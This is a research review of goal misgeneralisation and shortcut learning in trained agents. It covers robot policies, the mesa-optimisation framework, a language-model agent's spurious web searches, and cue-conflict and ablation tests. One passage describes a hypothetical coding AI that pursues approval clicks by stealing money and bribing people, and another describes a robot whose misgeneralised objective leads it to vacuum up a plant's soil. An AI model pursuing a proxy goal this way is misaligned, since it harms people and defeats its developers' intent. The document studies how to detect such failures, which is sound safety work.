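Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous than a lost skill. Their argument can be set out in three steps:

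1. The agent keeps its skills after the shift.
2. The cue has taken the place of the intended goal in guiding its behaviour.
3. The agent therefore uses its skills to pursue the cue, and greater skill can do greater harm.

Whether the skills survive depends on what changes. Moving the coin in CoinRun leaves the platforms and enemies unchanged, so the cues that guide the agent's jumps still work. Repainting the Khepera's walls changed the cue it steered by. Experimenters can choose a change that affects only the goal, but a robot that moves to another building may face new lighting, floors and furniture as well as a misplaced lamp. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers designed many of the known examples to show goal misgeneralisation, so these give little idea of how often it happens in practice. The sphere-visiting agent is better evidence on this point because its developers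 built it for another purpose.

The claim that the cue has replaced the goal is often too simple. The coin had some influence on Langosco's agents, and the agents trained among monsters still collected apples. In CoinRun the actor and critic had learned different proxies, so what counts as the agent's goal depends on which of the two one examines. Running right while avoiding obstacles might also be a habit that isn't aimed at any outcome. Brown and Young's results more strongly support describing agents as having goals, because one set of scores predicted an agent's choices across hundreds of new situations.

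If both claims hold, skill can increase the harm. The sphere-visiting agent would have lost fewer points if it had got stuck. But the harm also depends on the cue. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of sums in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables. When they asked it to add 6 and 2, it first asked what 6 was. The wrong goal, asking at least one question before answering, delayed the user by a few seconds.

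Shah and colleagues illustrate how a wrong goal could be catastrophic by imagining a very capable programming system trained on human approval of its code. The system has learned to pursue clicks on the "merge" button, which accepts new code into a project. For a long time, writing useful code is the best way to get clicks, but later the system finds that it can steal money and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues expect events to unfold differently, but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

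The imagined system invents new ways to reach the proxy, which the agents in these experiments did not do. The CoinRun agent ran and jumped as it had in training. The argument for catastrophe therefore needs a further premise about how an agent chooses its actions.

### Does a goal require internal search?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the search that produced it.

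Training is itself a search, for parameters θ that give good behaviour. If it produces a network that also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective. In an idealised case, the two searches fit together like this:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

O_base is the training objective, and O_mesa, the mesa-objective, is the objective the network uses to choose its policy π. Training evaluates only the resulting behaviour, so it can favour any mesa-objective that leads to good behaviour during training. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that searches for routes to red things will do as well as one that searches for routes to doors.

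Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is what an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, though a trivial one. Langosco and Shah each define goal misgeneralisation in terms of behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

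An agent can pursue the wrong thing without any internal search. For example, a lunar lander trained only with red landing pads could be controlled by a list of rules: if the red ground is to the left, fire the thrusters one way; if it is to the right, fire them the other way; if it is directly below, descend. If this lander starts above a blue pad and a red crater, it will make a controlled landing in the crater. Its controller compares no plans and contains no objective, yet the failure looks just like goal misgeneralisation.

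Defenders of the search-based account reply that such simple controllers are not the main worry, because they doubt that lists of rules could make an agent capable enough to pose a serious risk. Critics answer that a list of rules could determine when to call a powerful planning program, for instance to find a route. The program would then do exactly what the rule required, and the fault would lie in the rule. The defenders consider this an ordinary search whose objective changes with the situation.

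The lander example shows that a competent agent can go wrong in this way without searching. Search matters more to how far the agent might go. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to do this is to clean the floor. If the robot later finds a potted plant, a search for ways to collect more dust could lead it to vacuum up the soil. Fixed rules for cleaning floors would not lead a robot to touch the plant.

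Even so, Hubinger and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. An agent that runs to the end of a level might not find a new way there if the old one were blocked.

### What was the agent tracking?

Even when an agent plans, its behaviour may not show what its goal is. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The timing of the reward shows that the designers care about the lamp, but an agent that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises light.

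Philosophers have debated a similar problem in living things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why a simple causal theory, on which a mental state is about whatever causes it, cannot account for mistakes. If a small fox makes Joan think "cat", the theory implies that her thought is about cats or small foxes, so she is not mistaken. Teleological theories allow for mistakes by appealing to functions, usually the effects for which natural selection or learning preserved a state. A state can have the function of indicating cats and sometimes fail to do so, just as a heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping.

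In 1986 the philosopher Fred Dretske tested this idea on bacteria that contain chains of tiny magnetic crystals, which turn the cell like a compass needle. In the northern hemisphere, the Earth's magnetic field slopes downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that swims to magnetic north also swims down, away from oxygen-rich surface water, which is toxic to it. In the southern hemisphere the field slopes the other way, so a northern bacterium moved there swims up towards the oxygen and may die. The example simplifies real bacteria, which also respond to oxygen itself, and biologists have found some in a New England pond that swim south.

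Whether the transplanted bacterium has made a mistake depends on what its crystals are supposed to indicate. If their function is to indicate magnetic north, they are working correctly, but in a place where this doesn't help the bacterium. If it is to indicate oxygen-poor water, they are giving a false reading. Natural selection does not obviously settle which function they have, because the same swimming led the bacterium's ancestors to both.

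Dretske thought the question has no definite answer for such a simple organism. The answer becomes clearer for an animal that can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones. If an animal finds water by sight, by sound and later by a smell it has learned, water is what all these cues have in common, even as the set of cues changes.

Ruth Millikan's answer starts with the part of a system that uses a signal. *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains her distinction between producers and consumers with monkeys' alarm calls, which one monkey makes and others "consume" by reacting. A call's content is the circumstance in which the reaction would help the consumers survive. In the bacterium, the consumer is the parts that propel the cell. Swimming in the indicated direction helps only if oxygen-poor water lies that way, so the signal is about the water, and it is false in the wrong hemisphere.

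Karen Neander looked instead at the part that produces the signal and what it was selected to respond to. The crystals respond to the magnetic field and cannot detect oxygen, so on this approach they indicate the direction of the field. The transplanted bacterium detects that direction correctly and dies because following the field no longer leads it to safety.

PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* describes this indeterminacy as the main objection to teleological theories of mental content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports an apparent consensus that no solution so far is convincing, though it ranks Millikan's as one of the two best.

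These theories were made for organisms, but some proponents, including Dretske, allow that learning as well as evolution can create functions. The theories lead to different diagnoses of the CoinRun agent. Training strengthened the agent's actions because they led to the coin. On Millikan's approach, the internal signals that steer the agent could therefore be about the coin's location, in which case an agent that runs past the coin has the right goal but false information. On Neander's approach, the signals are about whatever the network responds to, perhaps the end wall, and they are accurate, so the fault is in what the agent pursues. Dretske would probably find no definite answer, because the agent had no varied set of routes to the coin.

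Anyone who says the agent "wanted" to reach the end of the level is choosing one of these interpretations. The experiment shows only that the agent usually goes to the end of the level when the coin is somewhere else. We would have better reason to say the agent wanted this if it found new routes when the usual one was blocked, made consistent choices in new situations, and kept pursuing the proxy despite evidence that doing so no longer led to the intended goal.

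The sphere-visiting agent comes closest to the last of these tests, because it received its recent rewards as an input. If it had been trying to visit the spheres in the correct order and was only misinformed about that order, it could have inferred from the penalties that it should stop following its partner. It kept following, which is evidence against the idea that it had the right goal and false information. The evidence is not decisive, because the partner had always been right during training, so the agent may never have learned that a penalty could mean the partner was wrong.

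## Do today's robots and language-model agents still rely on shortcuts?

Robots and language-model agents still rely on shortcuts. In tests from 2025 and 2026, robot policies that almost always succeeded on familiar tasks often reached for where an object used to be, or carried out an old task when given a new instruction. The newest policies do better, though many still fail most of the time when objects move or the task changes. In a controlled experiment, training led a language-model agent to search the web because of an irrelevant label in the question.

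### Robots that take written instructions

Most of the robots in these tests use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, already trained on large amounts of images and text, and train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. In some designs this network outputs the movements itself, while in others, such as π0, a second network called an action expert turns the first network's internal representations into movements.

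Developers hope the robot will inherit broad knowledge of objects and words from the vision-language model. But if the camera image alone reveals which task the demonstrator was doing, the policy can match the demonstrator's movements without using the instruction.

Xing and colleagues argue that large robot datasets make shortcuts easy to learn. They compared the opening images of episodes in 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million episodes that different groups gathered independently with different robots. The images varied far less within each part than in the datasets used to train vision models. Even DROID, a robot dataset designed to be diverse, fell short of the vision datasets by several orders of magnitude on their measure. The parts also hardly overlapped, so the background or camera angle often reveals which part an episode came from, and therefore which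 tasks are likely.

To describe how closely the task goes with the scenery, they use normalised mutual information:

Ī(u,v) = 2I(u,v) / (H(u) + H(v))

As before, u is what matters to the task, such as the instruction, and v is what doesn't, such as the camera view. I(u,v) is the information that one gives about the other, and H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits. The result is 0 if u and v are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no views, and in which u and v are independent within each dataset, Xing and colleagues prove that

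Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v in both datasets. If each dataset has one task and one camera view, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the view gives the task away. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common views, C is 8 bits and Ī falls to 1/3. Variety within each dataset therefore weakens the link even when the datasets have nothing in common. Overlap weakens it too. If both datasets used the same views in the same proportions, the view would reveal nothing about the task.

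Xing and colleagues tested this in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They trained policies on two small datasets, each with its own range of camera views, object positions and instructions. They then tested the policies on camera views from one dataset combined with object positions and instructions from the other. A person rated how far each policy carried out the task that had been paired with the camera view in training. Widening the range of views in each dataset, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced reliance on the camera view and raised success above zero. The policies stopped following the view before they learned to do the right task.

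More variety can also increase reliance on shortcuts. The researchers raised the number of camera views from two to ten but gave each task its own view, so the view alone identified the task. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, then fell to zero in the crossed tests.

On a physical robot arm, the π0 policy that chose its task from the camera viewpoint had a shortcut score of 0.6 and succeeded in 20% of the crossed tests. After Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, the shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%. The policy stopped relying on viewpoint even though viewpoint and task were still correlated in the enlarged dataset, which kept the original pairings. If the third object made up half of each dataset, for example, Ī would be 0.4.

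### The same demonstrations, different policies

Shortcut reliance depends on the policy as well as the training data. Gerigk and colleagues repeated the viewpoint experiment with several policies trained on the same demonstrations. When the two views differed most, π0 attempted the task associated with the view in 99% of the crossed tests, and its successor π0.5 did so in 100%. SmolVLA, a much smaller policy, did so in none of them.

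SmolVLA still didn't follow the instruction reliably. It succeeded in only 10% of the crossed tests, compared with 62% of the tests with familiar pairings, so it mostly failed in some other way.

When the researchers reset SmolVLA's action expert to random values before training, the model's average shortcut rate rose from 0% to 17%, though the rate varied widely between training runs. This suggests the action expert's earlier training on robot data had helped the model avoid shortcuts. The researchers also built versions of SmolVLA around other vision-language models. The version that used Qwen2.5-VL, the model with the best general benchmark scores of those they tried, had a high shortcut rate and a low success rate.

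Gerigk and colleagues found that robot policies relied more on a shortcut when the cue was stronger. On a physical robot, they trained policies to put a green cup on the right and a purple cup on the left, then asked for the opposite. One SmolVLA variant followed the cup's colour instead of the instruction in 17.5% of these tests. When the purple-cup demonstrations also had a blue towel in the background, it followed the cues in every test. The original SmolVLA's rate rose from 0% to 27.5%.

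### Moving the objects and changing the instruction

Researchers planted the cues in those experiments, but the standard version of LIBERO contains one by accident. Each of its 40 tasks has 50 demonstrations, all with almost the same layout. The test scenes differ from the training scenes only by shifts in object position that *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls visually imperceptible. A policy can therefore score highly by remembering where the objects were during training.

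*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of these tests at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the ten policies it tested.

| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Background changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
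| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 34.3 |

Not all of these drops indicate shortcuts. Moving the camera changes where everything appears in the image, so a policy that attends to the right object may still misjudge where to reach, which would be a capability failure. Apparent robustness can also be misleading. Several policies coped well with changes in lighting, but they also had a camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes less. With the main camera blacked out, three of them still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tests.

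Other tests by Fei and colleagues reveal more about which cues the policies use. Adding distracting objects hardly affected several policies, but moving the target object sharply reduced their success. When the researchers deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, so the scene must have been enough to identify the task. They then changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, for example replacing "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero, and the policies usually still picked up the original object.

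Replacing the target in this way is a cue-conflict test. It separates two cues that always appeared together in training to see which one the agent follows. Here the scene indicated one task and the instruction another, and the policies mostly followed the scene.

Fei and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that almost all the policies ignore language. Rewording the instruction lowered π0's score by 33 percentage points and OpenVLA's by 50, but it would not have affected a policy that ignored the instruction. Deleting the instruction also lowered scores considerably on LIBERO's longest tasks.

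Zhou and colleagues found even larger drops in success in their LIBERO-PRO tests. OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in more than 90% of the standard tests but failed every test in which the researchers swapped the positions of objects. Policies still reached for an object's usual place after the researchers had removed the object, and they made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. π0.5 did somewhat better, with 38% success on one group of tasks with swapped positions.

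In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) measured how far an object has to move before the policy π0.5 fails. π0.5 picked up the object in all 200 tests with the usual layout, in about 60% when the object was 14 cm from its usual place, in about 10% at 28 cm and in none at 35 cm. Half the tests at 35 cm were impossible for any policy, but π0.5 also failed the possible ones. The gradual decline suggests that π0.5 relies only partly on remembering where the object usually is, because a policy that only replayed a fixed movement would probably have missed almost every time at 14 cm.

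Singh and Kanjilal also describe a flaw in how researchers have run LIBERO-PRO's changed-task tests. The benchmark stores the new instruction inside each task file, but commonly used testing programs take the instruction from the file's name, which still describes the old task. These programs therefore give the policy the old instruction but grade it on the new task. In an independent re-run that they cite from an online discussion, π0.5 succeeded in 4% of the changed tasks with the old instruction and 26% with the new one. Some published scores near zero may exaggerate the fault, but 26% is still far below π0.5's 97% on the original tasks.

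### Have newer policies improved?

The best scores have risen. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares about 20 policies, including the one it introduces, which scored 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus. π0.5 scored 84.4%, and π0 had scored 53.6% a year earlier. Progress on LIBERO-PRO is slower. The new policy had the best average there, 63.2%, compared with 58.6% for π0.5.

Policies tested on LIBERO-PRO fail mainly when the layout or task changes. Average scores understate this weakness because two of the four changes tested alter neither. Liang and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded in 85.4% of tests with altered objects and 95.5% with reworded instructions, but in only 28.2% with moved objects and 25.3% with a new task. X-VLA, another recent policy, succeeded in 0.8% of tests with moved objects and 6.8% with a new task.

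Other policies from 2026 are just as uneven. The one in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) succeeds in 98.4% of the original tests, but in 8.8% of those with moved objects and 5.0% of those with a new task. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that scores 88.6% with reworded instructions and 9.8% with a moved camera. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 96.2% of tests in which the arm starts in another pose, but only 58.4% of those with a rearranged layout. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports the most encouraging of these results, an average of 45.0% across LIBERO-PRO's moved-object and changed-task tests.

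Liang and colleagues also built a test in which episodes in the same group start from identical images and differ only in the instruction, so the scene cannot reveal which task the robot should do. The best policy averaged 61.2%. It always chose correctly between pressing and lifting a stapler, but stacked three blocks in the requested order only 10.8% of the time. Stacking is also harder to carry out, so the low stacking score may reflect poor execution as much as a failure to use the instruction.

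### More data or more varied data?

Larger datasets and models have not by themselves eliminated shortcut reliance. Three policies trained on the large Open X-Embodiment dataset still show shortcut behaviour (see the example below). Liang and colleagues' policy has 2.4 billion parameters and outperforms several that are two or three times as large. Singh and Kanjilal's policy averages 72% on LIBERO-PRO with 0.21 billion parameters. Tripling the size of the part that produces its movements added one percentage point.

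Training on varied data has helped more, mainly with the features that vary in the data. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional simulated demonstrations with altered conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose was different.

Singh and Kanjilal generated about 130,000 demonstrations in which almost every object stood somewhere new. Their policy succeeded in 59% of tests where objects had swapped positions, compared with 21% for π0.5. It did worst, relative to other policies, when the objects' appearance changed, which was the one feature they had not varied. They also gave the policy an explicit list of object positions but did not test the data and the list separately, so much of the improvement may come from the list.

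Liang and colleagues added training examples made from 24 million still images. Software drew a virtual robot into each image and calculated how the robot should move to follow an instruction. Because one image could go with many instructions, a policy could not infer the movement from the image alone.

The results for π0.5 seem to conflict. It handles exchanged positions better than π0, which scores zero, and Zhou and colleagues attribute its advantage partly to more diverse training data. But it relied on the shortcut every time in the experiment with planted camera views. This is probably because developers train such policies in two stages. Broad data in the first stage can teach a policy to locate objects, but a few narrow demonstrations in the second can still teach it that the camera view determines the task. LIBERO scores have the same limitation, because most of these policies had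 their final training on LIBERO's nearly fixed layouts.

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got more robust results with a different kind of training. They trained a general reasoning model with 27 billion parameters by reinforcement learning in simulation, without demonstrations. At each step, the model looks at the camera images, reasons in writing and specifies where the gripper should go next. It is rewarded only if it completes the task.

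This model succeeded in 74.4% of the standard LIBERO tests, well below the best imitation-trained policies, but in 57.4% of tests that set a new task in a familiar scene. Tang and colleagues compare the second figure with 0.75% for π0.5, which comes from the original LIBERO-PRO results and may be too low because of the wrong instructions. Their model's success rate is still more than twice the later estimates of about 25%. They changed the underlying model, the training method and the way the robot receives commands together, so the comparison cannot show which change made the difference.

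### A label that triggers a web search

Language-model agents act by writing text, some of which calls tools such as web search or a program interpreter. The agent reads the tool's output and then continues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether reinforcement learning can teach such an agent to choose a tool because of superficial words in the prompt.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for Python. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each training run, they added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. The cue was either a label that looked like a web index number, the word "reference" in brackets, or an instruction to put the final answer between special tags.

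After training, Yang and colleagues gave the agent maths problems with and without the cue. Searching the web did not help in either case, so any increase in searches had to come from the cue. The table gives the search rates in per cent for DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the agent had not trained on.

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
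|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |
| Answer-format instruction | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |

Before training, none of the cues changed the search rate by more than 0.4 percentage points. Checking the agent's answers might not have exposed the needless searches, because an agent can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. The agent answered 53.4% of the DeepMath problems correctly with the web index label and 54.0% without it.

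In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues added cues associated with programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems and then tested the agent on factual questions. This time, the cues had little effect on how often it used Python. The researchers attribute this to the agent's competence at each task. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, but its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. It had not learned to use Python more successfully, so it had no newly successful behaviour to associate with the cues.

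The cues' effect also depended on whether their meaning matched the tool. When the researchers put the programming cues on the factual questions, the agent learned to search just as well as before, but the cues increased needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points, compared with up to 39.2 for cues that suggested searching. Search-related cues on the maths problems had no clear effect on Python use.

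The evidence that meaning matters is fairly direct, since the task and the tool stayed the same while the cue changed. The evidence that competence matters is weaker. The task the agent learned always involved searching and the one it failed to learn always involved Python, so some other difference between the tools could explain the result. Training the agent until its maths improved would be a better test. Yang and colleagues also used only 30 training steps and one run per condition.

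Next, they varied how strongly the answer-format instruction correlated with factual questions in training. On DeepMath, the instruction raised the search rate by 21.7 percentage points when the correlation was perfect, by 12.1 at 90% and by 11.7 at 80%. The effect was zero at 70% and no more than about two points at 60% and 50%. The drop between 80% and 70% looks like a threshold, but its position is uncertain because they tested only one cue, with one run per level.

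The remedy was to reward the choice of tool as well as the answer. A second language model judged whether each call was necessary, meaning that a competent model could not have answered the question correctly without that tool. The total reward became

R = r − 0.5n

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of unnecessary calls. A correct answer after one needless search therefore earned 0.5, and after two it earned nothing.

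With this reward, the cues raised the search rate by at most 0.3 percentage points, and accuracy on maths did not fall. But the published results for the remedy cover only maths problems, where searching is never the right choice, so they do not show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it. The method also depends on the judge, which could penalise useful calls if it overestimates what the agent can answer without them.

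### Shortcuts from ordinary training

Planted cues show that training can produce a shortcut, but not how often this happens when nobody plants a cue. LIBERO's fixed layouts are one unplanned source of shortcuts in robots. Xing and colleagues found another case in policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot datasets. In a simulated scene, they told three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from another part. The researchers could not identify the feature of the scene that caused this, and they do not know which shortcuts are most common in such large collections.

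Language-model agents can also build a shortcut into a program. *RHO* (2026) describes a coding agent that controls a robot by writing and revising software, with no network training on LIBERO. It scored 45.0% overall on LIBERO-PRO's moved-object and changed-task tests, but only 12.2% on one group in which the named object had moved. Its program included a grasping routine with hand-fitted settings that did not work at the new position. The imitation-trained policies made the same kind of mistake, but here the fault was visible in the code.

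Yang and colleagues' evidence on tool choice comes entirely from planted cues. Their answer-format instruction is realistic, though, because developers often use such formats in systems that retrieve documents. To look for the same fault in a deployed agent, researchers could search its training data for labels or formats that nearly always accompany one tool, then add them to questions that don't need that tool.

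## How can one find out which cue an agent uses?

A high score in training or on new cases from the same setting doesn't show which cue an agent uses. If the designers tested the lamp-following robot in more rooms furnished by the same people, it would again outscore a robot that recognises the dock, and a larger test would only make this ranking more certain.

Failures in the rooms where the lamp stands elsewhere can show which cue the agent uses, but these rooms make up only about 2% of the total, so the failures look like ordinary error. Someone would have to sort them by the lamp's position to see the pattern, and only a person who already suspected the lamp would think to do that.

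Researchers who train agents on Atari video games usually test them on the same games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) argue that this practice hides shortcuts. They altered 17 games in about 30 ways, mostly making them easier for people. In *Freeway*, for example, the player takes a chicken across a road, and in one altered version all the cars stand still. Every type of agent scored lower on the altered games overall, while people adapted far better.

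People found the altered games easy, so added difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop, but unfamiliarity might. To rule that out, testers have to change as little as possible besides the suspected cue, as Urzelai and Floreano did when they repainted the walls.

### Separating cues that went together

For the lamp-following robot, a cue-conflict test needs four kinds of room. Each has one alcove, which contains the lamp and the dock, only the lamp, only the dock, or neither. The rest of the room is empty. The testers run 100 trials in each kind of room and count how often the robot drives into the alcove. They can't simply count successes, because the robot cannot succeed in a room without a dock. These results are invented:

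| | Dock in the alcove | No dock in the alcove |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp in the alcove | 98% | 88% |
| No lamp in the alcove | 32% | 10% |

Comparing the rows shows that the lamp adds 66 percentage points when the dock is there and 78 when it is not, an average of 72. Comparing the columns shows that the dock adds 10 points with the lamp and 22 without it, an average of 16. So this robot relies mainly on the lamp but can recognise the dock to some extent. A robot that ignored the lamp would have the same figures in both rows.

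The dock may seem to matter less when the lamp is present only because the rate is already 88% and can't rise much further. The robot drives into an empty alcove by chance 10% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured a similar baseline in their maze experiments by making one of two objects invisible. Agents on their way to the visible object still stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object in 80% of trials as a full preference.

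Many cue-conflict tests only put the cues in direct conflict, with the lamp in one alcove and the dock in another, and report how often the agent follows each cue. The best-known examples use pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. Geirhos and colleagues used such pictures to argue that image classifiers rely more on texture, whereas people rely more on shape.

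*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how a preference score can mislead. A classifier that names the shape in 80% of the pictures and the texture in 20% gets the same score as one that names the shape in 8% and the texture in 2%, even though the second hardly uses either cue.

Restricting the possible answers adds to the problem. When classifiers could choose from all their usual labels, they named the shape in 4% of the standard test pictures and the texture in 21%. When they could choose only from the test's categories, these figures rose to 20% and 30%. People testing a robot would make the same mistake if they counted only the trips that ended at the lamp or the dock.

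When a test sets two cues against each other, an agent can also follow one because the test makes it unusually strong. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture in the standard test pictures covers the background as well as the object. They instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. ResNet50, a common image classifier, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture, but only 28% when they cut the photographs into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape.

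Burgert and colleagues conclude that such classifiers rely mainly on local shape, but they did not weaken the two cues equally. By their measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. This imbalance may account for some of the difference in accuracy.

### Switching off an input

In sensor ablation, testers switch off one input and measure how much worse the agent performs. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with the video game *Pong*, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The researchers made the computer opponent's paddle invisible to agents that had learned to play well. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, even though the opponent still played and the ball was still visible.

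The game's program makes the opponent follow the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were more than 99% correlated. The agents had learned to position their own paddle by watching the opponent's. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents might use this cue.

Hiding the opponent's paddle creates an image that never occurred in training, so unfamiliarity could explain part of the drop in performance. Another version of the game reduces this problem by keeping the paddle visible but stopping it whenever the ball approaches the agent. The objects look normal, but the paddle's position no longer shows where the ball is. Blüml and colleagues report that performance falls in this version too.

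Switching off a robot's sensor can give the controller false information. An infrared reading of zero normally means open space to the Khepera's controller, so if the robot crashes with a sensor switched off, it may have responded to the false zero. Testers can reduce this risk by replacing the sensor's reading with a typical one, or with one from another part of the arena.

Ablation can also miss a cue that reaches the controller by two routes. Suppose the robot detects the lamp with both a light sensor and a camera, and drives to it if either one responds. Each detects the lamp in 90% of rooms, and their misses are independent, so the robot reaches it in 99%. Switching off either input lowers the rate by only nine points, so the lamp seems to matter little, even though switching off both lowers the rate to zero.

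The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit among inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when switched on, taken over all the orders in which testers could switch the inputs on. In the example, the light sensor adds 90 points if it comes first and 9 if the camera is already on, so its value is 49.5 points. The camera's value is the same, and the two add up to the full 99. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies this method to the units inside neural networks, using random sampling to estimate the values.

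### Looking inside the controller

In *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992) examined by hand two evolved networks that controlled simulated robots. Each robot had two simple light sensors as eyes and had to reach and stay at the centre of a circular arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling. The two networks came from separate populations but produced similar, nearly ideal behaviour.

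The researchers recorded the activity of every unit while the robots moved, then removed the inactive units from the wiring diagrams. They also turned off the networks' internal noise to make the remaining activity easier to follow. One unit in the first network acted as a switch. Bright light kept it active while the robot approached the centre. There, the black walls filled more of the robot's view, the unit became inactive, and the robot began to spin on the spot.

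This unit had originally received signals from a touch sensor, so its label in the diagram would have been misleading. The second network worked differently and used only its right eye.

Both robots used brightness to find the centre, and how bright the centre looks depends on the ratio of wall height to floor width. Cliff and colleagues identified this shortcut without having to see either robot fail. They recognised that the controllers depended on the ratio, which had stayed the same throughout evolution. In an arena with higher walls, black would fill more of the first robot's view, so it would probably start spinning too early.

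Each of these networks had only about 15 units. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters, one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. When the cheese was not in its usual corner, this agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

Mini and colleagues first looked for what predicted whether the network would reach the cheese, using about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at a fork. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model using three distances was right 82.4%. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after the researchers controlled for route length, so the network seems to respond to cheese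 that looks close.

They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In eleven channels, the activity followed the position of the cheese.

To find out whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their activity with activity from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the network mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

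Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. But moving the cheese steered the mouse better than editing all eleven channels did, so the network must have had other ways of locating the cheese. Switching off the eleven channels might therefore not stop the mouse from finding the cheese, just as switching off the light sensor did not stop the robot from finding the lamp.

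Importance maps are a quicker way to examine a network. They highlight the parts of an image that most affect its output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), such maps suggested that little except a *Pong* agent's own paddle affected its output as the ball approached. The maps that Delfosse and colleagues made for their agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible even though the agents could not play without seeing the opponent. A map can show that a paddle affects the output without showing that the network uses it to locate the ball.

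Delfosse and colleagues found the cue by building a controller that people can read. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distances between them, and chooses a move with a decision tree. In *Pong*, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This gave the researchers the idea of also hiding the opponent from ordinary neural networks.

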